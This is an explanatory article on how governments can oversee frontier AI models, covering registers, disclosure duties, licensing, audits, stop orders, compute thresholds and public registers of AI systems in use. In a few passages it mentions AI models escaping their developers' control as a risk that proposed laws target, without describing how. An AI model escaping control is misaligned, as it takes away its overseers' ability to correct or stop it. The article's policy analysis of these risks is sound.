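# Government oversight of advanced AI models: public registers and direct control

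## What governments can do about advanced AI models

Governments oversee advanced AI by trying to learn what the most capable models can do and, in some circumstances, by restricting them. The lightest measure is an official register of which models exist and which companies make them, and the strictest is an order to withdraw a model from use. Since 2023, legislators have proposed a wide range of measures between these two and passed some of them.

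A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers usually identify it by the computing power used to train it. General-purpose models are awkward to regulate because the company that trains one, its *developer*, does not build it for a single use. The developer trains it to pick up patterns in text or images, and other people then use it for tasks such as drafting contracts or summarising medical notes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are developers. A hospital or software firm that builds a product on one of their models is a *deployer*, and the product, once in use, is a *deployed system*. Its users may not know whose model it runs on.

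A law can attach duties at any point on that chain. New York City, for example, makes employers responsible for audits of the hiring software they use, even when another firm wrote it. The example comes from *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), an article by Guha, Lawrence and other lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford. For the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes control, the developer is the natural one to regulate, because only the developer can examine the model before release or hold it back.

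### The information gap

The developer also knows far more than the state does. It tests the model before anyone outside the company uses it, and it decides what to say about the results. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief by the same team, described legislators who depend for expertise on a small number of self-interested private actors who know about the risks. The pattern still held three years later. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, the White House came to consider government review of new models in reaction to one that already existed. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos and, in April 2026, released it to a restricted group, amid reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

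Staffing makes this worse because fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite. Even an agency that received a developer's test results might struggle to judge them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

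Developers know more about their models than the state does, but they do not know everything. A model's abilities can grow after release, when someone trains it further on new data, finds a better way of prompting it or connects it to other software. Developers also cannot foresee every use. A government can demand existing test results, but a filing requirement alone will not produce knowledge that nobody has yet. Someone has to obtain that knowledge by testing the model or observing what happens when people use it.

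### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

Governments have six main instruments. Some yield knowledge, some yield a veto, and one is meant to yield both.

| Instrument | What it does | When it acts | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | A public body keeps an official list of models, developers or deployed systems, with set fields of information. | Before or after release | Knowledge |
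| Disclosure duty | A developer must publish information or report it to a public body, but needs nobody's permission to proceed. | Before and after release | Knowledge |
| Pre-release testing | A government body or outside party examines a model before the public can use it. | Before release | Knowledge, plus a veto if release depends on the result |
| Outside audit | An independent party checks a developer's claims and conduct against a rule or standard. | Usually after release, at intervals | Knowledge, plus a veto if release depends on the result |
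| Licence | A developer may not train or release a model until the state gives permission. | Before release, and afterwards if the state can revoke it | Both |
| Stop order | A public body orders a developer to withhold, restrict or withdraw a particular model. | Before or after release | A veto |

These names fit real rules less neatly than the table suggests. Guha and colleagues distinguish disclosure from registration by whether the public or the government receives the information, but acknowledge that real schemes mix the two. US law speaks of pesticide "registration", yet the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves a product, so the scheme works as a licence. A disclosure rule can be so expensive to meet that it keeps most firms out of the market, as a licence would. An audit becomes a licensing condition if the government must review it before the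 model can be released. The surest way to place a rule on the scale is to check what happens when a developer files nothing or reports something alarming. If the developer can still release the model, the rule gives the government information at most.

US political support has shifted from strict controls toward lighter ones, then part of the way back. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged Congress to create an agency that would license advanced AI systems, and Stanford HAI counted two bipartisan pairs of senators with their own licensing proposals. According to CSIS, the strictest state bills later failed, including a California bill with a provision for shutting models down. Several states instead passed lighter laws, over federal opposition, that make developers publish their safety frameworks (written accounts of how they assess and reduce severe risks). After Mythos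 appeared, the federal government moved back toward control, and by the end of June 2026 it had set up a voluntary scheme for access to models before release and had used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A month later, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary as an open question. In September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, according to the Associated Press. Bills with compulsory audits and shutdown mechanisms are now before Congress, according to Tam's law-firm summary, *United States*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the incoming Democratic majorities will press for rules on frontier models but, with a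 Republican in the White House, does not predict what will pass.

### Register or control?

Monitoring and control depend on each other, so they are only partly alternatives, although debates about these instruments often come down to choosing between them.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt an AI model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The department would depend on reports to know when to use this power. Developers would have to report major safety incidents, and outside evaluators registered by the department would have to tell it of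 an imminent risk within 72 hours.

A register lays some of the same groundwork. Suppose two hospitals and a bank each report a dangerous failure. Unless the regulator can tell whether the reports concern one model or three, it cannot see a pattern, and it does not know which developer to call. Guha and colleagues point out that registration lets regulators group reports by model in an adverse-event system, the kind drug regulators use to collect reports of harm.

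Public registers also depend on direct control, since governments often have to force organizations to disclose information. US law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database. In one sample that Guha and colleagues cite, almost 55 percent of trials broke the reporting rules, although late reporting can bring fines of thousands of dollars a day. Officials had avoided punishing anyone, so sponsors had little reason to expect a fine.

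Research on financial disclosure is less one-sided. One study in the article found that the benefits of new accounting rules were concentrated in places that stepped up enforcement at the same time. Another found that hedge funds, whose disclosures went to sophisticated investors, reported more accurately after a disclosure mandate even without enforcement. The second result is the best evidence here for a register without powers behind it, but how far it applies to frontier AI is doubtful. Investors who dislike what a fund discloses can move their money, whereas the victim of a cyberattack carried out by a model was probably never a customer who could take their business away from the developer.

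A government needs information to control advanced AI models, and it will probably need some powers to get that information. It still has to choose who decides whether a model is released. Under a register or a disclosure duty, the developer decides and the state can object, while under a licence the state makes the decision.

That shift causes delays. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 2.8 years to review drug applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had cut the median for standard applications to 10.1 months, and researchers suspect that it saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence. AI models also change after approval, often because the developer is repairing a fault, so a licensing body has to decide which changes need a new application. If it requires too many new applications, it delays repairs.

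A body with a veto can block a model that would have done no harm, or approve one that does, in which case the model is released with the state's endorsement. Errors in a register do less harm, mostly because so little depends on an entry. But a government without a veto could not block a dangerous model, and nobody can estimate with any confidence how much harm would result. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of licensing is about the size of that harm.

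### Two tests of feasibility

Guha and colleagues offer a way to judge these proposals without first settling that argument. They ask whether anyone could comply with each proposal, and whether compliance would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost. Two tests help answer the first question.

*Technical feasibility* means that agreed engineering methods exist for doing what a rule demands. A proposal can fail this test because no such method exists. Specialists dispute, for example, whether anyone can reliably watermark AI-written text. It can also fail because its goal has several conflicting technical meanings, as "fairness" does, or because the method damages something else of value. A rule that every AI system must explain its outputs faces all three problems, since current techniques work poorly on the most advanced systems, experts disagree about which technique is right, and the more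 explainable model may be less accurate.

*Institutional feasibility* is the executive branch's capacity to write the rule and make it work. This requires money, staff who understand the models, and clarity about which agency is in charge. At least eight US agencies already regulate some use of AI, and the article advises against creating a new super-regulator above them.

A rule can pass both tests and be obeyed by everyone, yet still fail to achieve its aim. The article calls this *regulatory mismatch*. It also describes *value conflict*, where success on one aim undermines another. For instance, checking a system for racial bias requires personal data that privacy rules tell agencies not to collect. The article's main example of mismatch is biological weapons. In 2023 a class exercise at MIT suggested that chatbots could help a novice towards obtaining a pandemic virus. But according to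 the article, Wikipedia gave much the same pointers, and inspecting the laboratories that synthesise dangerous strains might prevent more harm than restricting language models. This comparison is dated because it covers chatbots of 2023, whereas the Associated Press describes current frontier models as solving complex, multistep problems independently. It is still useful to ask of any proposal whether the rule addresses the way the harm would occur.

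Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing each fall short of their purpose in a different way. Disclosure informs people only if they can understand the information, act on it and check it. Even for food labels, an apparent success, federal auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of some 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Disclosures that nobody checks can leave the public too trusting.

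Registration is supposed to show the government where the risky models are. The entry criteria have to be measurable, such as a model's size, but small models keep acquiring abilities that only large ones used to have. If the paperwork also drives away academic and open-source researchers, who have produced much of what outsiders know about these systems, the government may know less than before.

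The problem with licensing is setting the standard. Engineers can design a crash test because they know how cars crash, but a frontier model has no single use to test for, so the licensing body must either guess at the uses or set vague conditions. Large companies can afford to satisfy vague conditions and small ones often cannot, which gives large companies a reason to ask for licensing. Audits are meant to verify what companies claim, but companies often choose the auditor and control what it sees. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil-rights audit. It appears to have limited the audit's scope, and it let people read the audit only after they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

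Because of the information gap, the article prefers to start with reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under public supervision, which would inform the government without requiring it to hire many specialists. Some of its objections to stronger measures have weakened since 2024. It considered AI regulation of every kind, from biased hiring to pandemics, and warned that a register might receive too many filings to handle, since Hugging Face alone already hosted more than 120,000 models. Proposals for frontier models are now much narrower. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that make very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Few companies are that big, so a regulator could read every filing but would have difficulty knowing whether the filings were true.

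## A register of frontier models: how it would work

The most detailed plans for a register of frontier models come from a group around Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed the idea in a short commentary, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), including Hadfield, specified what the register would record, field by field, in *AI Model Registries*. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) restated the case and also proposed a register of AI agents. All three are works of advocacy. When Hadfield first made the proposal, she was an independent policy adviser to OpenAI, one of the companies that would have to register their models.

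Their argument starts from the information gap, which also affects developers, since each can only guess what its rivals are building. Hadfield calls what the state is missing *legibility*, a term she takes from the scholar James Scott. States recorded surnames and land boundaries so that they could tax people, and later they required companies, doctors and cars to be registered. She wants frontier models registered to make them legible to the state too, before anyone decides what further rules they need.

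### What the developer files, and when

In 2023 the trigger was a model slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. McKernon and colleagues replaced this with numbers, chosen to leave out every model released before January 2024. A developer would have to file if a model met any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication.
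- Its training data ran to at least 10^14 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- It has at least 10^12 active parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses at any one time.
- Its training took at least 10^23 FLOP, and either the data came mainly from a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or someone has shown that the model makes such work easier.

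Hadfield draws the line where the government's knowledge of AI models ends, and she does not claim that models become dangerous at that point.

A developer registers a model before releasing it to the public. Other industries often require registration earlier. US pesticide makers must register before they start manufacturing, and nuclear operators must do so at the design stage. McKernon and colleagues chose release because a developer cannot report test results for a half-trained model, and because many models never leave the laboratory. They accept that a model could do harm before release, for instance if it escaped control during testing or someone stole it. This is a big concession, because a register that starts at release holds nothing on models that developers use only in-house.

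The form itself is long, although its designers call it minimal.

| Field | What the developer files | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | Ownership structure, major clients |
| Status | Release date, whether the model is still on the market, whether outsiders can obtain its parameters, data or code | – |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and active parameters | – |
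| Training compute | FLOP, including later training, to within 10% of an independent estimate | – |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, number and kind of layers, unusual features | Exact configuration |
| Hardware | Total computing speed, name of any cloud provider | Location of data centres |
| Security | Measures that protect the parameters, data and code | – |
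| Evaluations | Methods and results of the tests it has run | Any test it chose not to run |
| Uses | A plain description and the main alternative uses it knows of | – |
| Monitoring | What it watches for after release and what triggers a response | – |

The proposals differ slightly on training data. Hadfield's 2026 version includes the data's sources, whereas McKernon and colleagues left them out because developers would fight the requirement. Both would have developers report test results without prescribing the tests. McKernon and colleagues thought the science of evaluation was too immature in 2024 for compulsory tests. That is fair, but it means that developers who do little testing will have few results to report.

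A register is hard to keep up to date because developers rarely sell one fixed model. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI described it in 2020, and by 2024 people had counted at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a family through its most capable members. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the family's previous best by about 20 percent in size, training compute, data or some dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. The developer would have to start a new family after two years, and confirm or correct its filings twice a year.

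The 20 percent rule needs a fixed starting point. If officials compare each version with the one before, a developer can double a model's training compute in four steps of 19 percent without making a full filing. The half-yearly update should eventually reveal this, but perhaps only after customers have used the stronger model for months.

### Enforcement through customers

All three proposals rely on the developer's customers to help enforce registration. Hadfield and colleagues proposed making it unlawful to use the services of an unregistered model, and the later versions put the duty to check mainly on businesses. Employers already have to check that a new worker may legally work, and banks have to check that a company opening an account exists. A software firm would similarly check a model by looking it up in a public portal or relying on a digital certificate, like those web browsers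 use to verify websites.

This saves the government work, because a developer that skips registration loses its corporate customers even if no inspector notices. The rule also affects foreign developers, who must register to sell into the country. As a backup, McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a share of their annual turnover, so that the fines hurt large companies. They model this on EU privacy law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover.

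The same duty gives officials a way to stop a model. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that its rivals had never tested for, officials could suspend the registration of the models concerned, and every business using them would have to stop. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and suggests that customers' software might check a model's status each time it uses the model.

Suspending a model would not fully stop its use. McKernon and colleagues point out that once a developer has published a model's parameters, other people hold copies and nobody can withdraw them all. They also see little point in prosecuting individual users, so a ban on using the model would mostly bind businesses, and criminals would ignore it. A hospital whose software runs on a suspended model would lose that software immediately, so officials would hesitate to suspend the models that matter most.

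### Who may read the register

The proponents want the register to be confidential because attackers could use test results to learn what a model can do and how to get round its safeguards, and competitors could benefit from technical details. Tax offices similarly keep companies' commercial secrets confidential. When Hadfield and colleagues wrote in 2023, the draft EU AI Act would have put details of such models in a public database, and they presented confidentiality as a main difference between their proposal and the draft. Under the 2024 design, the public can find out only whether a given model is on the register.

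McKernon and colleagues also give the more practical reason that governments could set up a private register faster, because it would face less resistance from developers and less public scrutiny, which is an odd advantage to claim for an oversight body.

Secrecy also rules out the easiest check on the register, which is scrutiny by outside researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, already estimates which ones have passed 10^25 FLOP. When a developer discloses too little for a direct estimate, Epoch compares the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute it knows. If developers' figures were public, groups like Epoch could spot implausible ones. In a closed register, only officials can check the figures, and governments are short of people able to do it.

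A register that is partly public and partly confidential would keep most of the advantages of both openness and secrecy. US drug regulators publish which drugs they have approved but keep proprietary details confidential, and the EU publishes a chemical's hazard class but not its full composition. For frontier models, there is a strong case for keeping weapons-related test results and security measures secret, but a weak one for withholding the owner's name, the release date and the approximate training compute.

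### A second register, for agents

An *AI agent* is a system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out, for example by sending emails, signing contracts or running code. Hadfield uses an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who proposed testing an agent by telling it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might have to order stock, hire people and set prices.

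If the agent fails to pay a supplier, the supplier needs someone to sue. The obvious defendant is the person who instructed the agent, but the supplier may be unable to find out who that is. Company law dealt with this problem long ago by requiring every company to file a name and an address where a court can deliver legal papers. Hadfield wants agents to have a similar public, lasting identity. Private identification schemes could settle disputes between their own members, but they would not help a non-member harmed by an agent.

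The contents of the entry depend on who is liable. If the user or the developer is liable, the entry has to tie the agent to that person or company. Hadfield thinks lawmakers may one day let people sue agents directly, as they can sue companies. The agent would then need assets or insurance of its own, and the register would have to record them. In either case, people who deal with an agent would have to check its registration, so that officials could cut it off from business by revoking the entry.

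Unlike the model register, the agent register has to be open to the public, because its main users would be courts and people harmed by someone else's agent. It would also be far larger, since a developer releases a handful of models a year, while a single user could start hundreds of agents in an afternoon and shut them down the same day. Lawmakers have to decide what counts as one agent before anyone can build such a register.

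### Counting the computation

The 10^26 FLOP threshold in the 2024 design comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model above that threshold, or above 10^23 FLOP if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Developers of the most dangerous models also had to report how they protected those models, who held the parameters, and what they found in *red-teaming* (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm). The order did not say which red-teaming tests to run.

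McKernon and colleagues noted in September 2024 that no existing model had yet reached the threshold. The same month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports that would also have covered the coming six months. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that two publicly available models had passed 10^26 operations by April. The reporting duty ended at about the time models began to reach the threshold, so it offers almost no evidence on whether a register works. New York's registration portal for developers came later, under state law.

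The EU's lower threshold, 10^25, is in force. The law presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk", and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model's developer must notify the Commission.

To see which side of a line a model falls on, one can use a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is there because a model performs about two operations per parameter when it reads a token, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data:

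6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula agrees with one of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. One can also calculate compute from the hardware. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer ran Nvidia H100 chips for a total of 370,000 hours and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 490 trillion operations per second per chip.

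The larger model's training compute, 9.6 × 10^25 operations, is almost ten times the EU line and 4 percent short of 10^26. The model also does not meet McKernon and colleagues' conditions on data and size. If the developer then uses 5 percent more compute to make it better at writing code, the total rises to 1.008 × 10^26 and the developer has to file.

That 5 percent is smaller than the error the register would accept. McKernon and colleagues allow a reported figure to differ by 10 percent from an independent estimate, so a developer could report 9.6 × 10^25 for a model that used 1.008 × 10^26 and still be within that margin. An official could not prove that the developer should have registered. Later training may also account for more than 5 percent. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent of the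 total, which would put this model between 1.07 and 1.2 × 10^26.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that a legal definition of training compute would have to settle. One is whether to count the computation used when one model generates training data for another. Another is how to treat training runs that crash and restart from a saved copy. A future model might also keep learning while people use it, so its total would keep rising. As they say, these questions can be answered, but different states could answer them differently, and a company close to the threshold would have good reason to pick the answer that kept it below. Some companies may not even track the exact figure, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

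Another difficulty arises when a second company does the later training. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, a third is 3.2 × 10^25, and the extra 5 percent is only 4.8 × 10^24. If a 10^26 register adopted the EU rule, neither company would file, because the first would have stopped below the threshold and the second would have done too little training to count as the developer.

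### What the count misses

Training compute became the usual trigger because it is measurable and tracks ability reasonably well. Epoch AI points to the link between training compute and scores on standard tests. Developers can also calculate it before they know what the finished model can do, and no test of dangerous abilities can give a result that early.

The link between computation and capability is weakening, though, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight or nine months. If that continued, a developer could match the 9.6 × 10^25 model with less than 10^25 after a little over two years, and the new model would fall below both thresholds.

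*Distillation* is a quicker route, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model inherits much of the large model's ability without the high cost of training. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically needs less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), yet it can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

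A model can also do more of its work after training, by reasoning at length or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a model built to do this. His numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but the effect is real. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, and they think its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. A Microsoft paper put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, possibly in error. At that size it would have needed 1.7 × 10^14 tokens of training data to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is more than McKernon and colleagues' separate threshold for data.

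A fixed compute threshold covers more ordinary models over time. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 above 10^26 FLOP. Registry staff could review 81 filings, especially if developers grouped related models together, but many of the filings would describe models well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of such filings, but it would also exempt more small, capable models.

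Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but inadequate as a system of oversight. That seems right for a register. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer only has to fill in a form. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody will look for a model they have no reason to suspect exists. McKernon and colleagues try to cover such models with their fourth condition, which applies from 10^23 FLOP when someone has shown that a model helps with, for example, cyberattacks. But the developer will usually be the one to show this, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a rule that applies only to models with known dangers gives developers a reason not to look for dangers.

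### Registering companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. (Ball joined the White House science office after they wrote the paper.) Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms work at the frontier.

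Applying the rules to companies rather than individual models would avoid most of the counting problems above. Nobody would have to decide whether a crashed training run counts, and o1-mini would be covered because OpenAI is. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models it was training, storing or using, including models it never released. It would also report any decision likely to bring a large jump in ability, whether or not it called the result a new model. The rules could also cover risks that do not come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

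A company could try to avoid coverage by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. US banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, such splitting would be easy to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan find small developers that make dangerous models a harder problem, and say they have no very good answer to it. A specialist firm could build a biological design tool for far less than $1 billion, so a list of large companies would not cover it, though McKernon and colleagues' fourth condition might.

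With a register that lists only companies, a regulator also could not group reports of failures by model. Customers could not check whether a particular model was registered, and officials could not suspend one model without suspending the whole company. The sensible arrangement is to use spending to decide which companies must file, then have each one list every model it sells or uses internally. Specialised models in dangerous fields would still need their own criterion for registration.

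### What registers in other industries achieved

McKernon and colleagues rely heavily on precedent. The EU registers chemicals that a company makes or imports in amounts above one tonne a year, and the United States registers laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. But officials can also restrict a chemical, and they inspect the laboratories and run background checks on key staff. The examples show that registers are common but not what a register achieves by itself, and McKernon and colleagues give no measured results. Two other American registers have been studied more closely.

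The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The government publishes the figures, but the inventory sets no limits. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, but other pollution laws were tightening over the same years, so the fall alone proves little about the effect of publication. James Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industry, which is decent evidence that publication changed behaviour.

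Some of the improvement may have been only in the reported figures. Factories report a chemical only if they use more than a set amount of it. In *What Do We Really Know?*, Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts could have come from plants dropping below this threshold. A register of frontier models with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would likewise invite developers to stay below it and avoid reporting their models.

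ClinicalTrials.gov, the federal database of medical trials, also has a mixed record. Officials had avoided enforcing its reporting rules. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41 percent of them, and for 64 percent when late reports are included.

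Registering a trial in advance may have done more good than reporting its results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. From 2000, when researchers began to register in advance what they would measure, only 2 of 25 did, probably because researchers could no longer search through their results for something that looked good. The drop is very large, although the before-and-after comparison had few trials and no control group, and medicine changed in other ways over the period.

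These lessons point to problems with the proposals. The pollution inventory worked through investors and newspapers, who would see almost nothing of a confidential register. The trials database seems to have worked best when researchers made commitments in advance, but none of the three proposals would require developers to name their tests before running them. Customers' checks might secure more filings than the trials database gets, because unregistered developers would lose sales. The checks would do little for accuracy, since customers can see that an entry exists but not whether it is true.

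### Objections

Developers would worry first about trade secrets. The proponents answer that the model and its training data stay with the developer, and that the form asks only for a general description of the design. McKernon and colleagues admit that this lets a developer keep the description vague, and that officials will struggle to tell. The answer is still mostly convincing, because little in the form would let a competitor rebuild a model.

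Spies are more of a concern, because a single database of what every frontier model can do, and how each company protects it, would be very attractive to a foreign intelligence service. McKernon and colleagues leave out the location of data centres for this reason and ask for strict security, pointing out that governments already keep secrets about nuclear plants. They also note that hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office in 2015. The best protection is to collect less information. Officials could inspect a company's security measures on its premises and record only that they had done so.

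Some people also fear that a register is a first step to licensing. McKernon and colleagues say they do not intend it as a "foot in the door", and they reject licensing for now because nobody knows what standard to apply. Yet their list of what a register would make possible includes licensing, compulsory off-switches and limits on who may use a model. Hadfield and colleagues called registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing where lawmakers want it.

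The critics have a point about the register as proposed, as well as about what might follow. If businesses may not use an unregistered model, officials who can suspend a registration already have something close to a stop order. Hadfield would have them use it when "significant enough" risks appear, which leaves much to their judgment. A legislature that wanted only information could drop the power to suspend and keep the rest of the register. If it kept the power, it would need to say how serious a risk must be, who decides, and how quickly a developer can appeal.

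## Public registers of AI systems in use

A register of frontier models is still mostly a proposal, but many governments already publish lists of the AI systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki put the first two online in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a count of 69 such lists worldwide by 2024.

Registers of AI systems in use are meant for the public, while a model register would help officials find out which powerful models exist and who trained them. People can use a register of deployed systems to find out which public bodies use AI on them, where and for what purpose. Someone refused a work permit has little use for knowing how much compute was used to train a model, but she may well want to know whether software sorted her file before an officer read it.

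Registers of deployed systems also list different things from registers of frontier models. A border agency's name-matching tool can get a traveller detained, but it uses far less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, so it would never appear in a register of frontier models. A single frontier model can power chatbots and summarising tools in dozens of agencies. To trace a faulty model to the people it affected, officials would need both registers, and each entry for a deployed system would have to name the model it uses.

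Most governments have neither a compulsory nor a voluntary list of their AI uses. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey of 36 countries. The government used AI in at least one area in 35 of them, but only three had a compulsory list and another ten had a voluntary one.

### Four national registers

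| Register | Who files, and under what duty | What an entry covers | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch algorithm register, since December 2022 | National and local public bodies, with no legal duty | General information, responsible use, how the system works, details of the entry itself | 1,507 |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, since 2021 | Central government departments, compulsory since 2024 as a matter of policy | Purpose, owner, supplier, role of staff, data, risks | 133 |
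| US federal use-case inventory | Federal agencies, compulsory under a presidential order of 2020 and a law of 2022 | Up to 36 items, including purpose, stage, data, risks and appeals | 3,611 |
| Canadian federal AI register, since November 2025 | Federal institutions, under a government commitment | Purpose, users, stage, capabilities, data, results, developer, banks of personal information | 409 |

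*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) gives the Canadian figure. The other figures come from Das and Guha, who searched for registers in June and July 2026.

These totals are a poor guide to how much AI each government uses, because the registers have different rules about what to include. The British standard covers tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Canada's register also includes office software. About 86 percent of its systems are for the government's own employees, and many of those would probably not qualify in Britain. The US inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and five organisations account for 58 percent of its entries. NASA alone accounts for almost 15 percent, which may reflect how diligently it reports its systems as well as how much AI it uses.

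Some registered systems are not in use. Of the 409 entries in Canada's register, 44 percent were still in development and 39 percent, or about 160, were in production. In the Dutch register, 91 percent were operational.

Requiring public bodies to file entries does not guarantee a long register. Dutch bodies have no legal duty to file, but their register has eleven times as many entries as the British one, partly because it includes municipalities. Even so, Nieuwenhuizen (2024), as summarised by Peljto and colleagues, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

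### The EU database for high-risk systems

The EU is planning a database that will include AI systems used outside government. Under the AI Act, companies must register AI systems for high-risk uses, such as those in schools, policing or the management of workers, before putting them into use. The European Commission's *Article 71*, an online edition of the relevant provision, sets out the duties to enter information. The company that provides a system enters its details, and a public authority that uses the system must register that use, but private users don't have to. A rejected job applicant could therefore look up a CV-screening product and find out who makes it and what it is for, but not which private employers use it.

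Most of the database will be open to the public and readable by software. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a closed section. This is a large exception, since people can rarely avoid the police or the border authorities. Details of real-world trials will also stay closed unless the company agrees to publish them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended these rules. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

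A provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls under a high-risk use, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider is then exempt from most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems but still has to register. The Commission proposed dropping that requirement. Industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators feared it would create a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

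The final law keeps the requirement but shortens the form. A provider still has to name the legal exemption it relies on, but no longer has to list the countries where it offers the system or summarise its reasons, the part of the public entry that outsiders could most easily have disputed. National authorities can ask for the provider's full assessment, though they would first need some reason to be suspicious.

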